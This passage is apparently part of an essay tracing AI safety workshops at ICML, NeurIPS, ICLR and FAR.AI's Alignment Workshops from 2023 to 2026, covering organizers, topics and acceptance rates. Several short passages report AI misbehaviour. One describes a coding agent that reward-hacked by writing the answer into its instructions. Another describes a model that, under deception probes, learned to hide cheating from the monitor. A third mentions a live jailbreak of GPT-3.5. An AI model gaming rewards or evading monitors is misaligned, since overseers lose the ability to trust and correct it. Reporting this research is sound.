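The topics and two-track division in SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) are almost the same as in 2024. SoLaR (2025) lists three invited speakers. Yulia Tsvetkov spoke on the safety and ethics of language model agents in health care. David Duvenaud, a co-organizer of Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017, argued that alignment is not enough, because institutions and states may seek power after AGI. Golnoosh Farnadi had helped organize the algorithmic fairness workshop whose schedule clashed with SoLaR's the year before.

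It is unclear whether SoLaR met again in 2026. A workshop with similar aims, Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models, took place at NeurIPS in Mexico City in late 2025. NeurIPS (2025) describes it as an interdisciplinary forum for ethical and socially conscious research. Diyi Yang (2025) gave a keynote there, two years after her talk at the first SoLaR, but one shared speaker is not enough to make the workshop a continuation of the series.

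### Returning participants and joint papers

The organizers set no measure of success in their calls. At a minimum, success would require people from both communities to return, and some did. Choi went from speaker to organizer, and Hannah Rose Kirk went from author to speaker. Zekun Wu and Adriano Koshiyama presented work on detecting stereotypes in both years, and Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr presented work on attacks or evaluation in both.

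Joint papers would be stronger evidence. Contact does seem to go with new collaborations, at least within one community. Abhay Sheshadri, Phillip Guo and Hadfield-Menell were each on a different paper in 2023. A year later they wrote a paper with eight others on making models more robust to persistent harmful behavior. They may have met elsewhere, and all three were already working on safety.

The best example of joint work between policy and technical researchers is a pair of 2024 papers on liability for AI agents, which Lisa Soder wrote with Connor Dunlop, Julia Smakman, Weiwei Pan and Siddharth Swaroop. One of them applies findings from machine learning and human-computer interaction to policy. Pan and Swaroop also had a paper on measuring model bias at the 2024 workshop. Soder had previously co-written a 2023 paper on how outsiders could scrutinize advanced language models.

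The 2024 author lists contain no equally clear case of safety and FATE researchers from the first workshop writing together. Choi, Sap, Jiang and Pyatkin did co-write a paper on safety moderation, the screening of harmful requests to a language model, so some researchers known for work on norms and bias were taking up safety problems. A year is a short time to meet, agree on a project and finish a paper, so later author lists would be a fairer test, especially if they were used to compare people who attended SoLaR with similar researchers who did not.

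## New organizers in 2023 and 2024

SoLaR was one of several workshops that new teams started after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. At NeurIPS 2022, two teams with a total of eleven organizers ran the general safety workshops. At NeurIPS 2024, 47 people organized six safety workshops, and 44 of them had not been on either of the 2022 teams.

In 2023 most of the other new workshops were still about security, reliability or explanation. ICLR had one in May on trustworthy and reliable large-scale models. In December, NeurIPS had one on multi-agent security, which covers what can go wrong when AI systems interact and some are hostile. NeurIPS also had XAI in Action, on explaining what models do. Most of its organizers came back a year later with three new members, according to NeurIPS.

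ICLR followed in Vienna on 11 May 2024 with the workshops Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models and Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models. ICLR accepted only 20 workshops that year because the venue had no rooms for more, as Walcott-Bryant, Tadesse and colleagues explain in *Announcing the Accepted Workshops at ICLR 2024*.

ChatGPT probably contributed to this growth by giving researchers in robustness, fairness, privacy and human-computer interaction the same kind of system to study. Anyone could now try a jailbreak in a browser. Safety also became a daily problem for companies with millions of users, and by 2024 the employees who worked on it were organizing workshops too.

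### ICML 2024

ICML's *Next Generation of AI Safety* workshop met in Vienna on 26 July 2024 with nine organizers, eight of whom worked for companies. Ian Kivlichan, Shibani Santurkar, Alex Beutel and Aleksander Mądry were at OpenAI, Mądry on leave from MIT. Preethi Lahoti and Ahmad Beirami were at Google, Adina Williams was at Meta, and Beyza Ermis was at Cohere, which develops language models. The ninth, Tatsunori Hashimoto, was at Stanford. In 2019, four of the eight organizers of Safe Machine Learning worked for a company, all at DeepMind. Santurkar had also helped organize Towards Trustworthy ML in 2020.

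The 2024 team divided safety by what companies were building, whereas earlier organizers had mostly divided it by how systems fail. The five trends in ICML's program include agents that act more independently, systems that handle audio and video, chatbots for social and personal conversation, and uses in law, medicine and mental health. The organizers asked practical questions about these trends, such as how to tailor a chatbot to its user without putting the user at risk.

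They also asked for work on content moderation and synthetic training data. In ICML (2024), they pointed to "complex trade-offs between safety objectives and operational efficiency". A safeguard that slows every answer or blocks harmless requests loses a company money and customers, a problem that academics seldom face. The organizers hoped that people from companies and universities would share best practices, data and evaluations.

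It is hard to tell how much of this came from the organizers' employers, because by then most people in the field were watching the same products. The call for ICML's *Trustworthy Multi-modal Foundation Models and AI Agents (TiFA)* (2024), held the next day, also covered agents, new kinds of input, and safeguards during development and deployment. But company staff are badly placed to ask whether their employers should be building more capable systems at all, which was the question SoLaR's organizers gave their panel that December.

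Alignment researchers contributed papers despite the emphasis on products. ICML lists about 75 papers for Next Generation of AI Safety. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley co-wrote two of them, and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who had attacked KataGo, co-wrote another two. Four of the organizers also had papers there, including Kivlichan and Beutel, who wrote one with John Schulman and seven others.

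Seven researchers, including Neel Nanda, Fazl Barez, Mor Geva and Max Tegmark, organized the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability at the same conference. The field tries to reverse-engineer trained networks to find out what procedures they have learned. The organizers welcomed any work that led to a principled understanding of a model's internals, as well as software, datasets, negative results and position papers. Nanda thought the field had been gaining academic legitimacy for some time and that the workshop was a late sign of it.

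ICML's description of the workshop does not mention safety, so the counting rule excludes it. It still mattered to safety researchers. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues had presented their analysis of GPT-2 small at the ML Safety Workshop. Research like theirs now had its own workshop, which may have drawn some papers away from the general safety workshops.

*Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* addressed a weakness in how companies train chatbots. The training method usually treats a person's choice between two answers as a slightly noisy sign of which one is better, and tends to assume that everyone has the same values. The organizers called such assumptions "highly questionable" and complained that alignment researchers had mostly neglected them. For example, a person may choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, or may be too tired to read either one properly.

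Saha (2024), in *[CFP] Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment Workshop, ICML, 2024*, sought help with this from other disciplines. She and her six co-organizers invited papers from behavioral economics, cognitive science, operations research and computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues' paper on the Borda count, from the first SoLaR, is the kind of work they wanted. Saha sent the call on 21 May, ten days before the deadline, so it could mainly attract people who already had a paper.

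These four ICML workshops all closed their calls for papers between 29 and 31 May. A paper on training language models from human feedback could arguably have fit any of them. A fifth ICML workshop, on markets in which AI agents trade, was partly about safety. Its organizers expected many existing methods for keeping groups of agents secure and cooperative to fail when the stakes were high.

### The safety workshops at NeurIPS 2024

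NeurIPS accepted 56 workshops for 14 and 15 December 2024 in Vancouver. Six clearly focused mainly on safety, alignment, trustworthiness or social responsibility. The program lists the organizers but not their employers, so the last column gives only the main institutions associated with each team around that time.

| Workshop | Organizers | Institutions include |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Generative AI | Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio, Bonaventure Dossou, Yilun Du, Dianbo Liu, Ling Pan, Tailin Wu, Dinghuai Zhang | National University of Singapore, Mila, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Westlake University |
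| Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents | Isabelle Barrass, Kimin Lee, Bo Li, Karthik Narasimhan, Alexander Pan, Dawn Song | UC Berkeley, KAIST, University of Chicago, Princeton |
| Red Teaming GenAI | Nil-Jana Akpinar, Valeriia Cherepanova, Niv Cohen, Bo Li, Avital Shafran, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, James Zou | Amazon, Stanford, MIT, Peking University |
| Pluralistic Alignment | Mitchell Gordon, Caglar Gulcehre, He He, Moksh Jain, Dongyeop Kang, Maarten Sap, Mikhail Terekhov, Ruyuan Wan, Amy Zhang | EPFL, Mila, Carnegie Mellon, University of Minnesota |
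| Responsibly Building Next Generation of Multimodal Foundation Models | Zhe Gan, Changhoon Kim, Siwon Kim, Maitreya Patel, Chaowei Xiao, Yezhou Yang | Arizona State University, University of Wisconsin–Madison, Apple |
| SoLaR | Yejin Choi, David Krueger, Maarten Sap and nine others | Cambridge, University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon |

Mila is a research institute in Montreal that Yoshua Bengio founded, and KAIST is a technical university in South Korea.

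Another six workshops are borderline.

| Workshop | Organizers | Why it is borderline |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatable ML | 9 | About the gap between research and regulation, which includes safety rules but also fair use |
| Evaluating Evaluations | 12 | About measuring the social impact of generative AI |
| Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation | 5 | Fairness is part of trustworthy ML, but the workshop deals with it alone |
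| AdvML-Frontiers | 10 | About attacks and defenses, with safety as one reason to study them |
| GenAI for Health | 5 | Has "Trust" in its title, but is equally about medical uses |
| Foundation Model Interventions | 7 | About controlling a model from the inside, partly to prevent harmful output |

Regulatable ML comes closest to qualifying as a safety workshop. Its organizers brought together policy experts and machine learning researchers because laws may require things that researchers don't know how to provide reliably, such as an explanation of a decision. But its main subject was regulation, and the same description could also fit a workshop on copyright in training data.

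The six clear cases had 49 organizer positions, filled by 47 people because Li and Sap each held two. Including the borderline workshops, 95 people held 97 positions. Li's two workshops ran at almost the same hours on 15 December, so she could not have attended both in full.

At NeurIPS 2022, TSRML had six organizers and the ML Safety Workshop had five, with nobody on both teams. A third workshop, on trustworthy embodied AI, also fits the rule by its title. The number of workshops doubled from three in 2022 to six in 2024. The number of organizers grew faster, partly because the average team grew from 5.5 people at the two general workshops in 2022 to about eight in 2024. At the earlier team size, six workshops would have had about 33 organizers.

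The borderline workshops are a poor measure of growth. Algorithmic Fairness was in its fifth edition and AdvML-Frontiers in its third, so both subjects had organizers before ChatGPT.

Li, Song and Xiao were the only organizers from the two 2022 teams who also helped run one of the six clear cases. Six others had organized the first SoLaR. The remaining 38 organizers had been on none of these three teams, although some had run workshops on other subjects or published on safety.

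Demand may have grown more than these figures indicate. Salim, Han and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Workshops* that they had turned away strong proposals on large language models to keep a balance among research areas. They could have rejected a good proposal on language model safety for that reason.

### Where the teams came from

Security researchers had the most experience of running such workshops. Li was on two of the six teams, and Xiao, who had worked with her on three earlier workshops, helped organize the workshop on multimodal models. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its faults before users or attackers do. The organizers of Red Teaming GenAI pointed out that developers had responded to red teaming by training models to refuse harmful requests, defending against jailbreaks and removing unwanted concepts, but that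 testers kept finding new failures.

Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents had organizers from both the security workshops and the ML Safety Workshop. Li had organized TSRML, and Song had been on the ML Safety Workshop's team with her former student Dan Hendrycks. Li and Song were working together again after being on separate teams in December 2022. Isabelle Barrass joined them, most likely from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that Hendrycks directs.

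The subject suited both security and alignment researchers. An *agent* here is a language model that can use software tools and carry out a task in several steps. Security researchers worry that someone will plant instructions in a web page that the agent reads, while alignment researchers worry that the agent will pursue its task in a way its user never wanted. In either case, a mistake can have consequences before anyone reads the output. The organizers also raised the problem of interactions between agents, and wanted the workshop to turn such questions into "concrete research agendas".

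Few of the NeurIPS organizers came from alignment nonprofits. If Barrass did work for the Center for AI Safety, she was the only member of the agents team from such a nonprofit. Nonprofits had other ways to bring researchers together, including their own meetings.

Company safety teams were most visible at ICML, through the Next Generation of AI Safety workshop. At NeurIPS, company researchers joined organizing teams led mostly by academics. Cherepanova and Akpinar of Amazon helped organize Red Teaming GenAI, and Gan of Apple helped organize the multimodal workshop.

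The Pluralistic Alignment organizers included researchers on language and on human-computer interaction. They looked to governance and consensus-building for ways to handle conflicting values, and asked how to collect data from diverse groups. Two of the Regulatable ML organizers, Himabindu Lakkaraju and Sarah Tan, had run the ICLR 2019 workshop on debugging machine learning models. Lakkaraju also helped organize the successor to XAI in Action, which took place on the same day as Regulatable ML.

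### Safe Generative AI

The Safe Generative AI team came mainly from deep learning research. Several members had worked with Yoshua Bengio on *GFlowNets*, a method of training a network to produce varied solutions to a problem, such as many different promising molecules. Bengio was already involved in safety and had given a talk on quantitative safety guarantees in New Orleans a year earlier. He was also an organizer of two other NeurIPS workshops in 2024, one on neuroscience and one on climate change, the second of which was on the same day as Safe Generative AI. With three workshops to organize, his being listed on the program is weak evidence of how much of the work he did.

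Safe Generative AI's organizers wrote in the conference program that generative AI had raised serious safety concerns, but "there has been no workshop focusing on this topic in the past two years." Taken literally, this is wrong. SoLaR had covered the safety of language models at NeurIPS in December 2023. ICLR's Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models had met on 11 May 2024, four weeks before NeurIPS's deadline for proposals. TiFA had opened for submissions on the same day, and its call covered image and video generators as well as language models. TiFA and Next Generation of AI Safety had also taken place before Safe Generative AI met.

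The organizers could more easily have defended the narrower claim that no recent NeurIPS workshop had covered the safety of generative models of every kind. SoLaR was only about language models, while the organizers' examples of generative AI included AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. As with TSRML's "first attempt", the organizers may simply have wanted their proposal to look new.

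The longer description on the workshop's own site, NeurIPS (2024), omits the claim and begins instead with many AI researchers' concern that advanced systems could put human society at risk, "especially if these systems become smarter than humans". The conference program leaves out this concern, just as the 2022 program left out the ML Safety Workshop's emphasis on existential risk.

The site then lists seven concerns, all of which apply to existing models: harmful content, attacks, privacy, bias, ethics, unfamiliar inputs and overconfidence. A robustness or fairness researcher could submit a paper without taking any position on systems smarter than people. Researchers worried about such systems had less guidance on what to submit.

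Liu (2024), in *[call for papers] Neurips safe generative AI workshop*, set a paper deadline of 4 October. This was four days after NeurIPS's original deadline for workshops to send authors their decisions, so the conference must have moved its date or made an exception.

Red Teaming GenAI and the agents workshop also started at 9 am on 15 December. Anyone interested in the safety of generative AI therefore had to choose among three workshops, although the topic had supposedly lacked one.

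### FAR.AI's Alignment Workshops

FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, runs a series of meetings called the Alignment Workshop. Gleave is the nonprofit's co-founder and chief executive. Many of the meetings take place just before a big machine learning conference, when researchers are already traveling to the same city. They are separate events, and the conferences' workshop chairs have no say in them, so they are not conference workshops under the counting rule.

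| Place | Date | Nearby conference | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | – | 80 |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | NeurIPS | 149 |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | ICML | 129 |
| Santa Cruz | 24–25 October 2024 | – | 160 |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | ICLR | over 150 |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | NeurIPS | – |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | – | – |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | ICML | nearly 200 |

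The dates come from FAR.AI's overview of the series, *Alignment Workshop*, and the attendance figures from its reports on individual meetings, such as *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) and *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University organized the first meeting, in San Francisco, to discuss alignment with leading machine learning researchers.

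FAR.AI hosted the second Alignment Workshop, held in New Orleans in 2023. According to *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024), it had 12 presentations and 25 lightning talks, and more than 500 guests came to an evening social. Zico Kolter jailbroke GPT-3.5 live and got it to explain how to hotwire a car. Gillian Hadfield, who had compared reward functions with contracts in 2017, proposed a national registry of AI systems. Sam Bowman reported tests in which debates between AI systems led to more accurate conclusions. At the ML Safety Workshop a year earlier, he and his co-authors had found that two rounds of arguments made little difference to accuracy.

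The meeting also had more money than most conference workshops. Good Ventures records a $166,500 grant for it, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. That is about $1,100 per participant, while Open Philanthropy's grant for the whole 2021 ICLR security workshop was $3,000. However, FAR.AI has to find its own venue, unlike the organizers of a conference workshop.

A program committee helps with each meeting, and its members change. *Vienna Alignment Workshop* (2024) lists Gleave and people from Google DeepMind, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, Oxford and the University of Texas at Austin. The San Diego committee included Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Roger Grosse of Anthropic and the University of Toronto. For Seoul, FAR.AI chose Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and Kimin Lee of KAIST, who had helped organize the agents workshop at NeurIPS 2024.

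Attendance is by invitation. People who want to attend can fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which asks about their job, research, goals and greatest obstacles to doing safety research. A link to a Google Scholar profile is "highly preferred". FAR.AI warns applicants not to expect a reply.

One attendee described the London meeting in *My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026). The attendee was on a selective AI safety fellowship in Cambridge and estimated that FAR.AI had invited about 15 percent of the fellows who applied, or around four people. This is only a rough guide to the odds of being invited, because it is one person's estimate from a small and unusual group. The attendee found the other participants friendly to newcomers and thought the selection had helped, because people trusted that everyone there had met a certain standard.

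A workshop with an open call selects papers, at least initially, whereas FAR.AI selects people. Anyone could submit to TiFA, for instance, and at least two reviewers judged each paper without knowing who had written it, so a student with no reputation could get in with a good result. A short list of publications could count against the same student at FAR.AI. However, FAR.AI's method suits government officials and others who have something to contribute but no paper to present. Some of them may also speak more freely at a private meeting.

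In Seoul, everything was off the record unless a participant agreed otherwise, though speakers in the main room could choose to go on the record. FAR.AI has published recordings or summaries of many talks. There is no list of papers to count, and outsiders cannot see who asked to attend and was turned down.

The talks would have suited an open workshop. In Seoul, according to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Chris Cundy of FAR.AI discussed *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, here for signs of deception. Developers could penalize a model during training whenever a probe detects deception. Cundy found that a stronger penalty mostly taught the model to hide its cheating, either by justifying it or by changing the activity that the probe reads. At some settings, however, the model worked honestly where it would have cheated without the probe. His paper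 received an honorable mention at ICML.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had helped organize workshops on reliability and alignment in 2016 and 2017, gave an example of reward hacking from his own work. He had asked a coding agent to improve the instructions for a program that solved a simple planning problem. The agent wrote the answer into the instructions, and the program got a perfect result. He admitted that he and other safety researchers had been slow to take reward hacking seriously.

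Several organizers of the 2024 conference workshops later spoke at FAR.AI's meetings. *San Diego Alignment Workshop* (2025) lists talks by Li, Song, Yisen Wang and Yoshua Bengio, and names Beutel as a speaker. Alan Chan of SoLaR and Irene Solaiman of Evaluating Evaluations spoke in Seoul. The visibility from running an open workshop may have helped some of them get invited, although Bengio and Song were well known long before.

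## Competition for workshop places in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS received 836 valid workshop proposals between them and had room for 186. NeurIPS received more than twice as many proposals as it did in 2024. These figures cover every subject, from drug discovery to wireless networks, and the conferences did not announce a separate figure for safety.

| Conference | Proposals | Places | Acceptance rate |
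|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 | 103 | 20 | 19% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 204 | 56 | 27% |
| ICLR 2025 | 122 | 40 | 33% |
| ICML 2025 | about 150 | 33 | about 22% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | – | 63 | – |
| ICLR 2026 | 135 | 40 | 30% |
| ICML 2026 | 247 | 44 | 18% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 454 | 102 | 22% |

The 2024 ICLR figures come from Walcott-Bryant and colleagues, and the 2024 NeurIPS figures come from Salim and colleagues. The 2026 figures exclude 16 invalid proposals at ICLR and 23 at NeurIPS.

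The number of places depends mainly on the number of rooms. ICLR had one day of workshops in 2024 and two in 2025, which doubled its places to 40. *Workshops at ICLR 2025* reports that the acceptance rate rose as a result, even though more teams applied. In 2026, ICLR again had 40 places, and the rate fell slightly.

NeurIPS added a second city in 2025, with 55 workshops in San Diego and eight in Mexico City. The Mexico City workshops had their own call, which NeurIPS (2025) announced in September, months after the San Diego deadline. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 48 workshops for Sydney, 28 for Paris and 26 for Atlanta. The Sydney workshops are due to take place on 11 and 12 December, and those in the other two cities a day later. Acceptance rates ranged from 21.5 percent for Sydney to 25.4 percent for Paris. If NeurIPS had kept to the 56 places it had in 2024, it would have accepted about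 12 percent of the 2026 proposals.

### How the chairs chose

ICML had the lowest acceptance rate of 2026. Its two workshop chairs, Gergely Neu and Courtney Paquette, divided the 247 proposals between them, so each proposal had only one reader in the first round. They rejected proposals with any shortcoming, such as unconfirmed speakers, an unworkable schedule, or a team that had not explained who would do what. They also rejected proposals on topics they considered irrelevant to ICML's audience. About 70 proposals were left, and the chairs were confident that all would have made great workshops.

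In the second round, they grouped the remaining proposals by topic and compared similar ones side by side. They reread each one and settled the list over several video calls. According to ICML, some of these decisions were subjective and reflected "our personal taste as scientists". They decided case by case whether to let a team run its workshop again or give a new team a chance at the same topic.

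Almost nine in ten rejected proposals failed in the first round. A safety proposal could therefore have failed because of a missing speaker, without the chairs comparing it with others on safety.

The chairs had told applicants that young series had a better chance than long-running ones. Six of the workshops they accepted are labeled as second editions and two as third, and none has a higher number. But they also accepted a workshop on high-dimensional learning dynamics, which had its third edition in 2025 and is on the 2026 list without a number.

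At least 60 of the proposals had some variation of "agentic AI" in the title, and many overlapped in scope and even in invited speakers. Only eight accepted titles contain "agent" or "agentic". If the chairs counted titles in the same way, these proposals had an acceptance rate of at most 13 percent, compared with 18 percent for all proposals. A team proposing a workshop on agent safety was therefore competing in the most crowded part of the field.

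ICLR kept its outside reviewers. In 2025 every proposal got at least three reviews, and the chairs began releasing them to applicants. Reviewers checked six fixed requirements, and the chairs then judged the top-ranked proposals on eight softer criteria. They tried to avoid having the same speakers and organizers at several workshops, and favored teams with links to the Asia-Pacific region, where the conference was held. In 2026 they also tried to avoid recurring topics. They asked teams not to add organizers or change titles after submitting, since either change could undo these checks.

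NeurIPS had trouble finding enough reviewers. For 2024 it invited 418 people and recruited 189, or 45 percent. For 2026 it invited 1,021 and recruited 353, or 35 percent.

### The limits on organizers

For 2026, NeurIPS limited each workshop to eight organizers and each person to two proposals. It introduced both rules "to safeguard the quality of workshops" and found five cases in which organizers had not followed them.

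Most earlier safety workshops would have met the first limit. Safe Machine Learning in 2019 had exactly eight organizers, as did Safe Generative AI and Red Teaming GenAI in 2024. The ML Safety Workshop had five. The following workshops would have been too large:

| Workshop | Organizers |
|---|---|
| Socially Responsible ML, ICML 2021 | 10 |
| Socially Responsible ML, ICLR 2022 | 12 |
| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2023 | 12 |
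| SoLaR, NeurIPS 2024 | 12 |
| Next Generation of AI Safety, ICML 2024 | 9 |
| Pluralistic Alignment, NeurIPS 2024 | 9 |
| Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models, ICML 2025 | 9 or 10 |

The last figure is uncertain because ICML lists the name Xinyu Yang twice, which could be a mistake or could refer to two people. Several workshops on related subjects would also have exceeded the limit, including Evaluating Evaluations in 2024, with twelve organizers, and Regulatable ML, with nine in both 2024 and 2025.

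Workshops on other topics also had large organizing teams. Of the 55 workshops in San Diego, 17 had more than eight organizers, and one on environments for training agents had 18. ICML's 2025 workshop on AI and mathematics had 23. It is unlikely that everyone in teams of that size did a substantial share of the work.

But the limit of eight organizers could make things harder for workshops that try to connect different communities. SoLaR needed organizers whom both safety and FATE researchers trusted, and having twelve places made that easier. Eight would still have allowed four people from each community, but with less room for students and people from other disciplines.

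The second limit applies to all proposals, including those NeurIPS rejects. Yoshua Bengio helped organize three NeurIPS workshops in 2024, so under this limit he would have had to give up at least one. Bo Li helped organize two that year and would have complied only if she had not been on any rejected proposals.

### Which series returned

Several series on safety or closely related subjects returned in 2025 or 2026. The table lists five and includes the editions that NeurIPS had accepted but not yet held.

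| Series | First edition | Second edition | Third edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability | ICML 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | ICML 2026 |
| Pluralistic Alignment | NeurIPS 2024 | ICML 2026 | – |
| Technical AI Governance | ICML 2025 | ICML 2026 | – |
| Agents in the Wild | ICLR 2026 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
| Trustworthy AI for Good | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 | – |

The Mechanistic Interpretability team grew from seven people to twelve for the San Diego workshop. NeurIPS lists Neel Nanda and Fazl Barez, who both helped organize the first edition, with Julius Adebayo, Andy Arditi, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Stefan Heimersheim, Andrew Lee, Anna Soligo, Martin Wattenberg, Sarah Wiegreffe and Kayo Yin. Under the NeurIPS limit on team size in 2026, they would have had to drop four members to apply. The series went back to ICML that year, though there is no evidence that the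 limit was the reason.

Mor Geva, another organizer of the first edition, helped run a different interpretability workshop at ICML 2025 with Wiegreffe. Its organizers were concerned that findings about the inside of models had rarely changed how people build them, and asked how such findings could improve alignment, robustness and performance in particular fields.

The Pluralistic Alignment workshop did not run in 2025. A new group held a workshop at ICML that year on a related problem, how to model the feedback people give AI systems. Its organizers were Belen Martin Urcelay, Micah Carroll, Maria Teresa Parreira, Thomas Kleine Buening, Andreas Krause and Anca Dragan. They brought in psychologists and economists, much as the organizers of Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment had in 2024.

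*Technical AI governance* is technical work that helps policymakers choose and implement rules. Ben Bucknall, Lisa Soder, Carlos Mougan, Siddharth Swaroop, Barez, Anka Reuel, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager organized the first workshop on it. Soder and Swaroop had written about liability for AI agents at SoLaR in 2024. Unlike SoLaR, the workshop had a technical specialist and a policy specialist review every submission, according to ICML. A policy paper with a weak technical argument was less likely to be accepted, and its authors got feedback from both specialists before the workshop. The organizers therefore needed many more reviewers with policy expertise.

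Agents in the Wild went furthest, with three editions in about eight months. Its subtitle, "Safety, Security, and Beyond", covers both the danger of someone hijacking an agent and that of the agent doing harm by itself. NeurIPS proposals were due on 6 June and the ICML edition was in July, so the organizers applied for the third edition before holding the second. They could tell NeurIPS how the April workshop had gone, but not whether people would still want to come after another one in July.

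NeurIPS required workshop applicants for 2026 to disclose whether any author had submitted a related proposal to another venue at the same time. It didn't forbid parallel submissions, and it accepted both Agents in the Wild and Trustworthy AI for Good after ICML had.

The two conferences' 2026 announcements list workshop titles but not organizers. The title Trustworthy AI for Good covers both research on making systems trustworthy and *AI for good*, the use of AI for aims such as better health care. Either topic could take up most of the program, so the title alone doesn't show how much of the workshop is about safety.

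Some other series also returned. Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models moved from ICLR in 2024 to ICML in 2025. Franziska Boenisch, Adam Dziedzic and four others started a workshop at ICML 2025 on models that memorize their training data, and it ran again a year later. A model that memorizes can leak private facts or reproduce copyrighted text, but it needs some memorization to do well on new and complex tasks. GenAI for Health, which is partly about trust, is due to run for the third time in Sydney.

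### How many were safety workshops

The next table shows the workshop counts from applying the counting rule to the conferences' lists. Workshops on only one part of trustworthiness, such as privacy, are borderline, as Algorithmic Fairness was in 2024. The 2025 counts for ICML and NeurIPS are based on the workshops' descriptions where the program has them. The counts for ICLR 2025, and for ICML and NeurIPS in 2026, are based on the titles in the announcements.

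| Conference | Safety workshops | Borderline |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment; Building Trust in LLMs | Financial AI; GenAI Watermarking; Uncertainty and Hallucination; VerifAI |
| ICML 2025 | Human feedback and alignment; memorization and trustworthiness; reliable and responsible foundation models; training data and trustworthiness | Actionable interpretability; machine unlearning; Technical AI Governance |
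| NeurIPS 2025 | Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI; Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems; Socially Responsible and Trustworthy Foundation Models | Constrained Optimization; GenAI for Health; Lock-LLM; Regulatable ML; Reliable ML from Unreliable Data |
| ICML 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Memorization and Trustworthy Foundation Models; Philosophy Meets Machine Learning; Pluralistic Alignment; Trustworthy AI for Good | Compositional Learning; Failure Modes in Agentic AI; From Frames to Stories; Technical AI Governance |
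| NeurIPS 2026 | Agents in the Wild; Child Safety in AI; Dynamic Alignment in Human-AI Coupled Systems; Secure and Trustworthy Quantum ML; Trustworthy AI for Good | Can We Trust the Judge?; Foundations of Language Model Security; GenAI for Health; two privacy workshops; Trustworthy AI Evaluation; Who Verifies the Agents? |

ICLR 2026 had at least three safety workshops: Agents in the Wild, Principled Design for Trustworthy AI, and a workshop on fairness in alignment procedures. The next table leaves out ICLR 2026 because this count may be incomplete.

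| Conference | Places | Safety workshops | Share | Share including borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 56 | 6 | 11% | 21% |
| ICLR 2025 | 40 | 2 | 5% | 15% |
| ICML 2025 | 33 | 4 | 12% | 21% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 63 | 3 | 5% | 13% |
| ICML 2026 | 44 | 5 | 11% | 20% |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 102 | 5 | 5% | 12% |

At NeurIPS, the share of safety workshops fell by more than half between 2024 and 2025 and then stayed about the same. The fall is smaller if borderline workshops are counted. At ICML, the share hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The numbers are so small that one more or one fewer safety workshop would have moved the NeurIPS share for 2025 by more than a percentage point.

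The three conferences together had nine safety workshops in 2025 and at least 13 in 2026. Part of the increase comes from repeated workshops. Agents in the Wild accounts for three of the 13 and Trustworthy AI for Good for two, which leaves ten different workshops. In 2024 there were at least 11, none of which met twice that year.

In 2025, San Diego had one workshop that clearly qualifies, Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI, organized by Zaixi Zhang, Mengdi Wang, Le Cong and four others. The other two were in Mexico City, and one of them was about robots and self-driving cars (NeurIPS, 2025). Without the second city and its separate call for workshops, NeurIPS would have gone from six safety workshops to one in a year.

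Only one of the six NeurIPS workshops counted for 2024, Pluralistic Alignment, appears again under the same name in the lists for ICLR 2025 or the 2025 and 2026 editions of ICML and NeurIPS. SoLaR had moved to COLM. The organizers of the other four may not have applied again, or the chairs may have rejected their proposals.

A search of workshop titles for "alignment" would pick up some workshops that were not about making AI do what people want. "Aligning Reinforcement Learning Experimentalists and Theorists", held in San Diego, was about getting two groups of researchers to work together. ICLR's series on *representational alignment* compares how brains and artificial networks represent the world. According to ICLR, the series' organizers counted 688 papers on that subject among the submissions to ICLR 2026, up from 303 two years earlier.

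Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning is a borderline safety workshop because it was about one mathematical method and its technical difficulties. Its organizers wanted to build requirements such as safety and fairness into training itself, so that a regulator could check whether a model satisfies them.

Lock-LLM was harder to classify as a safety workshop. Its organizers wanted to make language models resistant to unauthorized copying, retraining and editing. This is partly a safety problem, because retraining a model can remove its safeguards. But the organizers also wanted to protect the developer's intellectual property, which is mainly a commercial concern.

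The Compositional Learning workshop series, on how models combine familiar parts in new ways, also added "safety" to its title at ICML 2026. The first edition, at NeurIPS 2024, had the subtitle "Perspectives, Methods, and Paths Forward", and the second was called "Compositional Learning: Safety, Interpretability, and Agents". The organizers may have wanted to reach a wider audience or improve their chances of being accepted by the chairs.

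### Whether narrower workshops replaced general ones

If narrower safety workshops had replaced general ones, words for the narrower subjects should have become more common in workshop titles. The next table compares NeurIPS's workshop lists for 2024 and 2026. A title can count in more than one row.

| Titles containing a form of | 2024 (56 titles) | 2026 (102 titles) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 2 (4%) | 23 (23%) |
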